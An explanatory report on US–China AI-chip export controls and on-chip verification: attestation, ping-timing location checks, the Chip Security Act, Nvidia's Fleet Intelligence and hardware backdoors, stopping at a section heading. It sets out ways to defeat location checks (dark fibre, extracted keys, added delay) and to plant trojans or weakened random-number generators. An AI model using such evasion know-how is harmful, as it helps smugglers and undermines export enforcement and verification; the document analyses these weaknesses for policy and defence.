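# Semiconductor export controls and the joint development of on-chip verification by the United States and China

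## What is on-chip verification, and which AI chips may China buy?

On-chip verification uses features in a computer chip, or in its firmware, to produce evidence about the chip's identity, its location or the work it has done. The relevant chips are AI accelerators, which are processors built to train and run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known, and Huawei makes a Chinese line called Ascend. Researchers have proposed that rival states use such features to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Most of the proposals assume American-designed chips, but United States export controls have kept the most powerful of those chips from Chinese buyers since October 2022.

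Suppose the United States and China agree to tell each other before training any model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so a training run at the threshold would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months. Each government would want to know whether the other was running a cluster of that size and what it was being used for.

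Large data centres can be detected from outside by their heat, which shows up in infrared imaging, and by their heavy use of electricity. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Existing law offers little to build on. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari found no independent technical check on developers' own figures there or in the American and British arrangements. Two rivals would want better evidence, and the most direct source is the chips themselves, but the owner of the chips has a reason to forge that evidence.

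### From a key in the chip to an outsider's check

Digital signatures are the usual way to guard against forgery. A small part of the chip, the root of trust, holds secret keys that the owner cannot read or change. The chip can use such a key to sign an attestation, a statement about itself that an outsider can check.

At the factory, the manufacturer writes a secret key into each chip, for example by blowing a pattern of microscopic fuses, or has the chip generate the key internally. Each secret key has a matching public key, which anyone may know and which is used only to check signatures. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that this public key belongs to a genuine chip of a given model and serial number. Each time the chip starts up in a data centre, the root of trust computes a short fingerprint of the firmware before the firmware runs, and stores the result.

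Now an inspector in another country wants to know how many operations the chip has performed since last month. The inspector sends it a fresh random number. Call that number *n*, the firmware's fingerprint *h* and the operation count *c*. The chip returns *h* and *c* together with a signature, *s* = Sign(*k*, *n* ‖ *h* ‖ *c*), where *k* is the secret key and ‖ means that the three numbers are strung together. The inspector then makes four checks:

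1. The signature *s* fits the public key in the chip's certificate.
2. The certificate carries the manufacturer's signature.
3. The signed message contains the random number *n* that the inspector has just sent, so it cannot be a recording of an older and more convenient answer.
4. The fingerprint *h* belongs to a version of the firmware that the inspector has examined and accepts.

If all four succeed, the inspector knows that something holding the chip's secret key signed that count, on that firmware, after the question went out. But somebody could have copied the key in the factory or extracted it later with laboratory equipment, and the counter could miscount. The inspector also relies on the manufacturer to certify which keys are genuine, so a Chinese inspector checking an Nvidia chip has to trust an American company, and an American inspector checking an Ascend chip has to trust Huawei.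 Inspectors won't send questions to a chip that nobody has declared, so attestation also needs a reliable list of chips.

### Reporting and restricting

Attestation is a type of hardware-enabled mechanism, a term for any feature of AI hardware that reports on or restricts how the hardware is used. Ansari sorts twenty of these mechanisms, some on the chip and some in the surrounding data centre, into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For relations between two governments, it is mostly enough to distinguish features that report from those that restrict.

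A chip can report its identity, its location or its workload. The attestation described above establishes identity almost as a by-product. Location verification checks whether a chip is inside or outside a stated place. Workload is harder to verify. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper-generation accelerator, already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, according to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites. But engineers added these counters for debugging, and the chip's firmware can access them, so Ansari rates them the weakest basis for metering a determined adversary. Classifiers that infer the workload from such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures when operators were not trying to hide it. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises a training run as something else, as a state that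 meant to break the agreement would.

Restricting features limit the chip's operation. An operating licence in effect reverses attestation, because the chip checks the outsider's signature. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block controls logic that the chip needs to work, and keeps a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. Whoever holds the licensing key can sign a new licence, and the block checks that signature using a public key fixed in its read-only memory. Ten thousand blocks would take up at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

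A kill switch, which disables a device remotely, is blunter. The chip stops without a command if nobody renews the licence, but the power to withhold renewal is much the same as the power to order a shutdown.

A state that accepts reporting features gives up some secrecy. If it accepts restricting features, and another government or its companies hold the keys, it also gives up some control over whether its own data centres run. Both kinds of feature can use the same hardware. The RAND proposal would add logic to the H100's existing counters that sets a maximum under a licence, so the chip could limit use as well as measure it. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a proposed tamper-resistant processor of open design that sits beside the AI chip, could verify rules or enforce them. A government considering a reporting feature therefore has some reason to ask what else the same circuit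 could do after a firmware update.

Little of this is ready for use in a treaty. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering, are also the least mature. Among the studies in that review, Barnett and colleagues found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Aarne and colleagues estimated that full development would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough chips in use had the features. The total is five and a half to eight years from when a chip firm starts work. Which chips China can buy over that period therefore matters a good deal for any Chinese role in the work.

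### The controls, from 2022 to the H200

The United States Commerce Department introduced the present controls on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, says in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that they covered advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them and certain items for making semiconductors. Two further rules followed on 17 October 2023. The bureau said their aim was to restrict China's ability "to both purchase advanced computing chips and manufacture advanced chips critical for military advantage".

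The rules identify chips by performance rather than brand. Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090 covers the chips, and ECCN 4A090 covers computers and components that contain them. The main measure is total processing performance, which is a chip's rate of operations multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The 2022 test combined processing speed with the speed of a chip's links to other chips, and Nvidia soon sold versions in China with slower links. The 2023 rule dropped link speed from the test and added performance density, which is processing performance divided by the area of the chip. Without the density measure, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from many smaller chips.

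Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025. Three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that sales could resume, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025).

The H200 is a much stronger Hopper chip, and until the end of 2025 the United States reviewed applications to sell it to China under a presumption of denial. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it. A January 2026 rule made the change formal by moving the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar processors to case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to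 American customers for domestic use. Buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips for performance and security, so H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, must pass through the United States on their way to China. A 25% tariff applies when they enter the country.

### The position in early December 2026

Exporters need a licence to send any chip above the thresholds to China, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is Chinese. Washington considers each application for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, and refuses applications for more powerful chips. The administration did not approve Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). Treasury Secretary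 Scott Bessent confirmed on 20 November that the H200 remains the most advanced chip Chinese buyers may have, and said he expected no change, according to International Business Times Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. The H200 is now two generations behind Nvidia's newest family, Rubin.

Chinese companies have received far fewer H200s than Washington allows. The first chips went to China only in the summer of 2026, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). In late August, 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each recently received about 10,000 chips, while the American limit was 100,000 per buyer. Washington had approved ten Chinese companies by late August or soon after. In November, Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* relayed a Reuters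 report that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. There is no public total for the mainland, but several buyers with about 10,000 each suggests tens of thousands of chips.

The figure of 600,000 chips stored in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be $4,000 per chip, far too little for an accelerator of this class, so either most of the stored chips were not part of that quarter's sales or one of the numbers is wrong. The $2.4 billion also covers all licensed Hopper products, and Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200.

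Nvidia's sales to China are now close to nothing. In August the company said that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. The share rose to about 2.2% in the October quarter, based on sales of $2.4 billion and the data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion that Nvidia announced on 17 November. On the same day Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China, and gave no reason. Nvidia's outlook for the following quarter, as quoted in Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China.

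Both the American and Chinese governments restrict China's access to these chips. Washington refuses to allow exports of Blackwell and all later chips to China. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse legally counts as being in China. Beijing has held back the H200 to reduce dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies are short of computing power. A more generous American licensing policy would therefore not by itself put American chips, with or without verification features, into Chinese data centres.

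Chinese companies also lease computing capacity from data centres in Southeast Asia, which gives them access to chips they could not import. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Nikkei Asia and Singh) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. In November the Commerce Department moved to restrict the practice. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will supply a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It also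 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient belongs to a company based in the United States and the parties meet reporting requirements.

The rule took effect on 19 November. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data centre or across several linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the United Arab Emirates is also among the destinations that need a licence, with an exception for certain preapproved entities. The rule also removes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a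 worldwide licensing scheme that the government had never enforced.

To comply, chip sellers and data centres must investigate who owns their customers and who is using the machines. They rely largely on documents, and false ones can go undetected. Ansari's case for hardware mechanisms is that export controls depend on knowing where chips go and who uses them after the sale, but do not provide that knowledge. A chip that could attest to its location would help both an American export officer looking for smuggled goods and an inspector under the imagined agreement on training runs, and the same circuit might well serve both.

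That agreement remains hypothetical, though the two governments do talk. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule took effect, the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the rule earlier that week. Any plan for on-chip verification between the two countries has to work while they discuss cooperation on AI and dispute export controls, and it raises two questions. Can China help build, or come to trust, verification features on chips it is denied? And if Washington first uses these features to enforce its export controls, does that make them unsuitable for a treaty?

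## How does a chip prove where it is?

Exporters quickly lose sight of the chips they sell. Distributors pass them to resellers and resellers pass them to data centres, and a shell company in Malaysia can import chips legally, relabel the boxes and ship them on to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

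Location verification would get a chip's location from the chip itself. Satellite navigation works poorly for this because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed timing the chip's replies to a trusted server instead. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes this method as much less precise than GPS but difficult to falsify. A later guide with the same title draws on interviews with seven academics and sets out how such a system would run.

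### Timing a signed reply

Suppose an export licence names a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, as the home of a certain chip. Across the strait in Singapore stands a landmark server, a machine at a known place that times the chip's replies. The check goes like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Most accelerators cannot handle the network traffic themselves, so an ordinary processor beside the chip passes the messages on.
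3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature against the chip's certificate.
4. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because congestion can lengthen a round trip but cannot shorten it.
5. Other landmarks do the same from other places. Each turns its shortest time into a maximum distance, and the chip must lie within all of those distances.

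The signal has to travel out and back, so the distance *d* between landmark and chip obeys

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2,

where *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal. Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 km a second. If the reply reaches Singapore after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. An owner might use radio links, which are faster than fibre, but nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, at about 300,000 km a second, and at that speed the limit is 900 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. The chip is therefore outside mainland China at either speed.

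The reply places the chip within 900 km of Singapore, a circle that takes in all of peninsular Malaysia and most of Sumatra, so it doesn't prove that the chip is in Johor. That hardly matters for export enforcement, and the landmark could accept a much slower reply. A reply in under about 13 milliseconds rules out Hainan, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum.

The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature. At the speed of light in a vacuum, each millisecond of computing adds 150 km to the upper limit on the chip's distance, so a slow chip makes the limit less precise but still correct.

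Real internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so the physical limit is usually far larger than the true distance. The *Location Verification for AI Chips* guide therefore recommends first measuring delays between landmarks that are known distances apart. A curve fitted to these measurements gives a maximum distance for each delay, set so that about 95% of the measurements fall below it. In Europe, a method of this type located machines to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and researchers reached similar precision in the United States with 450. That is precise enough for most borders, but the Taiwan Strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest. There the guide recommends a dense network of landmarks, perhaps with authenticated satellite signals received through an antenna that the data centre would have to install.

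Calibration makes the location estimate more precise but less secure. Suppose the curve treats signals as if they moved at 100,000 km a second, and a smuggler in Hainan rents dark fibre, an unused cable, that runs straight to Singapore. The reply arrives after 20 milliseconds. The calibrated landmark places the chip within 1,000 km, so the chip passes. The physical limit, based on the speed of light in a vacuum, would be 3,000 km, which is too wide to clear any chip. According to the guide, such an attack takes money and specialised knowledge, and tracing the network path may expose it. That is a reasonable answer for a smuggling ring, but much less so for a state.

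Strictly speaking, the timing locates the chip's secret key rather than the chip itself. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a small computer in Johor, which would send fast, valid replies while the chip worked in Shenzhen. For the same reason, the processor that passes messages between the chip and the landmark must have no access to the key.

### Slow replies and silence

If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km, the limit at the speed of light in a vacuum. That circle contains the data centre in Johor and nearly all of China. The chip may be in Johor and the reply delayed, either because the line was congested or because the internet provider sent local traffic through another country, as happens in places with less developed networks. The chip may also be in Shenzhen, and the measurement cannot distinguish between these cases.

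An owner can add delay by routing traffic through a VPN or holding back the reply. Extra delay only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be, so a smuggler can't use it to fake proof that a chip is in Malaysia. But it does let the smuggler pass for an honest owner with a bad connection.

Missing replies are even harder to interpret. A firewall may have blocked the message, or the owner may have switched the chip off, scrapped it or sent it for repair. Avellar and Grunewald point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (IAPS, August 2026) that chips can't reply during shipping and warehousing, so the method would miss a diversion in transit. The H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong warehouses wouldn't reply either.

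Regulators can still learn from a chip's failure to reply if honest owners can prevent such failures. An honest owner in Johor can fix the firewall and produce a fast reply within days, which a smuggler can't do. The guide recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when suspicious readings persist. A registry of owners and expected locations would help, as would a duty to report resale and scrapping. The guide also raises the possibility that chips could slow down or shut off after failed checks, once tests had shown that the system was accurate and secure. The system would then restrict the use of chips as well as report on them, and a broken cable could stop a data centre.

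### What it would cost, and what it would miss

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways of checking on exported chips, all of which they think the United States could introduce within about a year. Three get the top rating for effectiveness: on-site inspections, delay-based location verification, and random return requests, in which an owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send a named chip to the nearest American embassy or trade office. Of the three, they class only delay-based location verification as not invasive.

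Location verification is also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The network figures come from an IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Spread over a million chips, the network would cost at most $12.50 per chip a year. A rudimentary version of location verification has already worked on Nvidia's H100.

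The estimate covers software and servers but not the inspectors who would follow up suspicious readings. BIS has few inspectors to spare, and the accredited private auditors that Avellar and Grunewald would like to use don't exist yet. Inspectors can also be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had sent servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A timed check of the machines in front of the inspectors would probably have exposed the replicas, because a replica has no secret key and could not have signed a landmark's challenge.

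The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, was less enthusiastic a month later. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) compares the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and recommends a central ping-based system backed by physical inspections. Pings cost less than inspections and scale better. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial", and expects verification to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it also finds significant shortcomings that limit the net value, and thinks the public debate has given them too little attention.

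The two studies disagree on some of the design. IAPS rates random returns highly, while CSET considers mail-in inspections less robust than pings. In the IAPS plan, chip manufacturers such as Nvidia would set up the landmarks. CSET would give that job to a third party certified by BIS, because a company that checks its own customers has a conflict of interest. CSET would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. BIS would let companies try different methods for a period before imposing any of this.

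Even a perfect system would show only where a chip is, not who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Chinese companies already get a good part of their computing by renting chips abroad, and a landmark would record all of those chips as compliant.

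### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced their own version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026.

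Representative Bill Huizenga, its main sponsor in the House, drafted a version for the annual defence bill in August 2025. Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, gave the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips before anyone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. An exporter could comply in several ways:

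- regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular certificates from a company with headquarters in the United States, or from its subsidiary, that it can account for all its chips and keeps them under secure control
- ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the Secretary of Commerce finds can establish location with significant confidence.

An exporter could therefore satisfy this draft without any on-chip feature. Licence holders would also have to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The department could keep a record of every chip's location and current user, which amounts to the registry the timing method needs.

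Huizenga's draft explicitly does not require a kill switch, a geofence (a limit on where the chip will work) or location hardware on the chip, but it doesn't forbid them either. The department would have two years to study improvements to the first mechanisms, and up to two more to require any it chose. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft from July of that year, included "workload verification methods" and ways to modify the functions of smuggled chips among the subjects of the study. Huizenga's draft lists neither, although the department could still examine "any other method". An agreement on training runs would depend on workload verification, so the later draft does less to encourage the kind of research a treaty needs.

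The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, Eastland cites unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, approved its inclusion in the final defence bill on 3 December and was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed. Congressional leaders had not yet released the text, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The version Eastland describes would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so it could probably be met without pings. Scott also approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

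### Can Nvidia do it?

The chip industry has opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, joined other trade bodies in asking Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor and former particle physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia told him something different in private. He told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*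 (2026) summarises Foster's account.

Foster's account would be weak evidence by itself, because he is promoting the bill and is the only named witness to these conversations, but it has some support. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The working prototype on the H100 also supports his account.

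The association may still be right about scale. A prototype shows that a cooperative owner's chip can answer a landmark, but not how many honest owners a worldwide system would wrongly flag or how well that system would resist smugglers who had studied it. The trade bodies wanted validation "at a global deployment scale" first, and the CAIS Action Fund replied that nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. CSET's trial period would be one way to resolve this.

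Nvidia was also reluctant for commercial reasons. Foreign customers may avoid chips that report to the US government, and Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's products soon after the bill appeared. Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, which would give such customers more cause for concern. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check before the chip could connect.

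### Fleet Intelligence

By the end of November, Nvidia was requiring some customers to use its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The company had announced the free software in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, and stressed at the time that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

The customer installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data about the chips' health, configuration and inventory to an Nvidia cloud service. A separate Nvidia service checks signed statements from the GPUs against reference records of approved firmware, according to Nvidia's technical description. The system estimates location by combining these readings with communication delays and other measurements, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*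 (2026) explains. The delays are between the chips and Nvidia's servers, so the principle is the same as in the Singapore example.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia said the tool is meant to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits" (Business Standard, *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*). Nvidia had reportedly already made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The company also said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

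The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a provider that ignores it. Some sellers have no objection. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Richard Rudometkin, sales chief at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026) that his company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped to get licences approved.

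According to Nvidia's installation instructions, attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs. Hopper chips can run the software without it, so the tool can't use a signature to confirm the identity of an H200 sold to China, and a customer who controls the server could feed the agent false data. The prototype used signed replies on an H100, which is also a Hopper chip, so the limit seems to come from Fleet Intelligence rather than the chip.

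### From "not in China" to "at the declared site"

Avellar and Grunewald present export enforcement as a chance to test tools for a later international agreement, but the system around the chip would have to change a great deal to serve that purpose. The table compares the enforcement version of that system, based on the American proposals and Fleet Intelligence, with what the imagined agreement on training runs would need.

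| | Export enforcement | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Claim proved | The chip is not in China | The chip is at its declared site |
| Chips covered | American-designed chips sent abroad | Powerful accelerators in both countries, of any make |
| Who runs the landmarks | Nvidia, or a third party that BIS certifies | Each government, or a body that both accept |
| Who issues the keys | The American chip designer | Designers in each country, under checks by the other |
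| Who sees the results | BIS, the chip designer and the customer | Both governments |

The treaty claim is much harder to prove by timing. If signals travel at fibre speed, showing that a chip is within 10 km of a landmark requires the whole exchange, including the chip's computation of its signature, to take no more than a tenth of a millisecond. The landmark would therefore have to be in or very near the data centre, so American inspectors would have to place equipment on Chinese soil, and Chinese inspectors on American soil. The *Location Verification for AI Chips* guide warns that China's Great Firewall and network layout may cause long delays and odd routes. It treats this as a minor problem because an enforcement system needs precision in the countries where chips may go, and China isn't one of them, but under a treaty half of the sites would be behind that firewall.

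Licensed H200s fall between the two columns. Huizenga's draft makes no exception for legal sales to China, so each chip would need a mechanism to show that it was at the place named in its licence. The United States would then be checking declared sites inside China, although it could do so through inspections instead of pings.

The Act would apply only to exports, so it leaves out every chip in an American data centre. If a treaty used the same list, the United States would learn where some of China's computing was and China would learn nothing in return. A reciprocal system would have to include chips in American data centres as well as Huawei's Ascend line, which would need its own keys and firmware that landmarks could check.

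Sharing the landmarks looks more manageable. A maximum distance from one landmark holds regardless of the other landmarks' measurements, so each government could rely only on its own landmarks. It would need to be sure that their clocks and positions were correct and that nobody in the host country had tampered with them.

For the treaty claim, the landmark need only share the chip's identity and whether the chip answered in time. The data that Fleet Intelligence collects on the health and configuration of every GPU would not need to be shared. A rival could learn a good deal from it about how a company runs its data centres.

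The keys are a harder problem, because timing a chip's answers can't establish its location if another machine can answer in its place. Neither Nvidia nor the American government gains from a false certificate in export enforcement, but under a treaty each side's inspectors would depend on the other side's chip designers. If a designer certified a second key, or kept a copy of the first, an ordinary server at the declared site could give fast, valid answers while the accelerator ran somewhere else.

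## Could China trust a verification feature on an American-designed chip?

A false certificate would deceive China about chips in the United States. American chips in Chinese data centres raise the separate fear that a feature meant to report a chip's location or use could also leak data or switch the chip off. China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of something similar in 2025 (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025).

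China would therefore have to trust both that the feature does nothing harmful on chips in China and that attestations from chips in America are true. Confirming one would not confirm the other, because a chip with an accurate operation counter can still contain a kill switch, and even if a chip has no hidden functions, its designer may have given somebody else a copy of its key, which can be used to forge attestations.

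### What China would need to know

If both countries adopted an operation counter for the imagined agreement on training runs, the design files would show Chinese engineers what the counter connects to. For chips in China, they would look for any link that lets an outsider slow or stop the chip. For chips in America, they would look for operations that the counter misses and commands that reset it.

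They would also need the firmware's source code, so that they could compile it themselves, compute its fingerprint and check that the chips report the same one. This check covers only the current version. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that FlexHEG devices could require a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the AI chip if none arrives. That would spread security fixes quickly, but whoever signs the updates could change what the feature does, or stop the chip by withholding one. China would probably want a veto over updates to its own chips. For American chips, it would only need to examine each new version in advance and reject attestations from any other.

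The keys matter mainly for the chips in America. Checking the design files can't rule out a copied key or a second certified one, because neither changes the genuine chip. Chinese observers would have to watch the manufacturer create the keys and issue the certificates, or at least check how the chips generate keys internally and count the certificates.

China would also need physical samples. It can take apart chips its own companies have bought, but it would need chips from American data centres to judge American attestations.

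### From a published design to a manufactured chip

A company could meet some of these demands by publishing its design. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for roots of trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) names both as possible building blocks for FlexHEG.

Reviewers can still miss a flaw in a public design. Aarne and Petrie mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a published American standard for generating random numbers that the National Security Agency may have weakened on purpose. Random number generators are a natural target because a chip's secret key starts as a random number. A faulty generator might produce only a trillion different keys, which would look random to anyone unaware of the fault. Someone who knew about it could try them all, find the one that matches a chip's public key and forge that chip's attestations.

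Such a trick is harder to hide when reviewers make the designers justify every choice. Aarne and Petrie expect this kind of review to work better for logic and software than for tamper-resistant enclosures, because engineers can often prove mathematically that a logic or software design meets its specification, while the science of tamper resistance is less settled.

Even a sound design describes only what the factory is supposed to build. Engineers turn the design into a geometric layout and the layout into photomasks, which the factory uses to print the chip layer by layer. Somebody could alter the circuit at any of these stages or during packaging. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) cites work in which researchers added harmful circuits directly to layout files, in very little time and with very little knowledge of the original circuit. A factory could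 weaken the random-number generator in this way without changing the published design.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors who don't trust a chip's designer must confirm both that the chip matches its design and that the design contains no backdoor. One open research problem they list is how to check a scanned chip layout against the code that describes the circuit.

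### Looking inside

The most direct check is to take the chip apart. Technicians remove the packaging, polish or etch away one layer at a time and photograph each layer with an electron microscope, as *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes. This destroys the chip. The technicians then compare the pictures with those of a "golden chip" known to be free of alterations. China could hardly accept a golden chip from Nvidia, since it might contain the same backdoor, so Chinese inspectors would have to compare the pictures with the design files.

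Today's accelerators may be too complex to check by imaging. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that they know of no way to image a leading chip's tens of billions of transistors, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying the chip, and they are unsure whether even destructive imaging would work. Some alterations would also be hard to see, because a factory could swap one small logic circuit for another that looks much the same. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), photographing a whole chip well enough to show the dopants, the traces of other elements that determine how its transistors behave, would be costly and difficult.

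Laboratories can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features, which is an argument for putting the verification logic on a separate, simpler chip. But Nvidia fuses the H100's keys onto the GPU itself, and a hidden circuit could sit anywhere on the GPU.

Electrical tests leave the chip intact, but they can miss a circuit that stays inactive until it receives a signal. If the signal is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second needs about 585 years to try them all. The signal could even arrive in the random number that a foreign inspector sends with each request for an attestation. China could prevent this by scrambling the inspector's number together with its own random number and giving the chip only the result. An inspector who knew both numbers could still check that the attestation was fresh.

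Inspectors could also watch the factory. Aarne and Petrie describe how this might work for FlexHEG's security processor. Each machine on the production line would make only the approved design unless an international representative authorised another. Cameras and resident observers from each bloc would watch the line. A party other than the manufacturer would test every processor, with each one assigned to a laboratory at random, and the processors would travel in tamper-evident packaging. An attacker would have to compromise several machines, steer the altered processors to a corrupt laboratory and avoid detection in the final sampling. Aarne and Petrie think this would be extremely difficult even for a small number of chips. But the plan is for a new processor made under joint supervision, and nobody supervises Nvidia's production this way.

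### Testing one chip in a thousand

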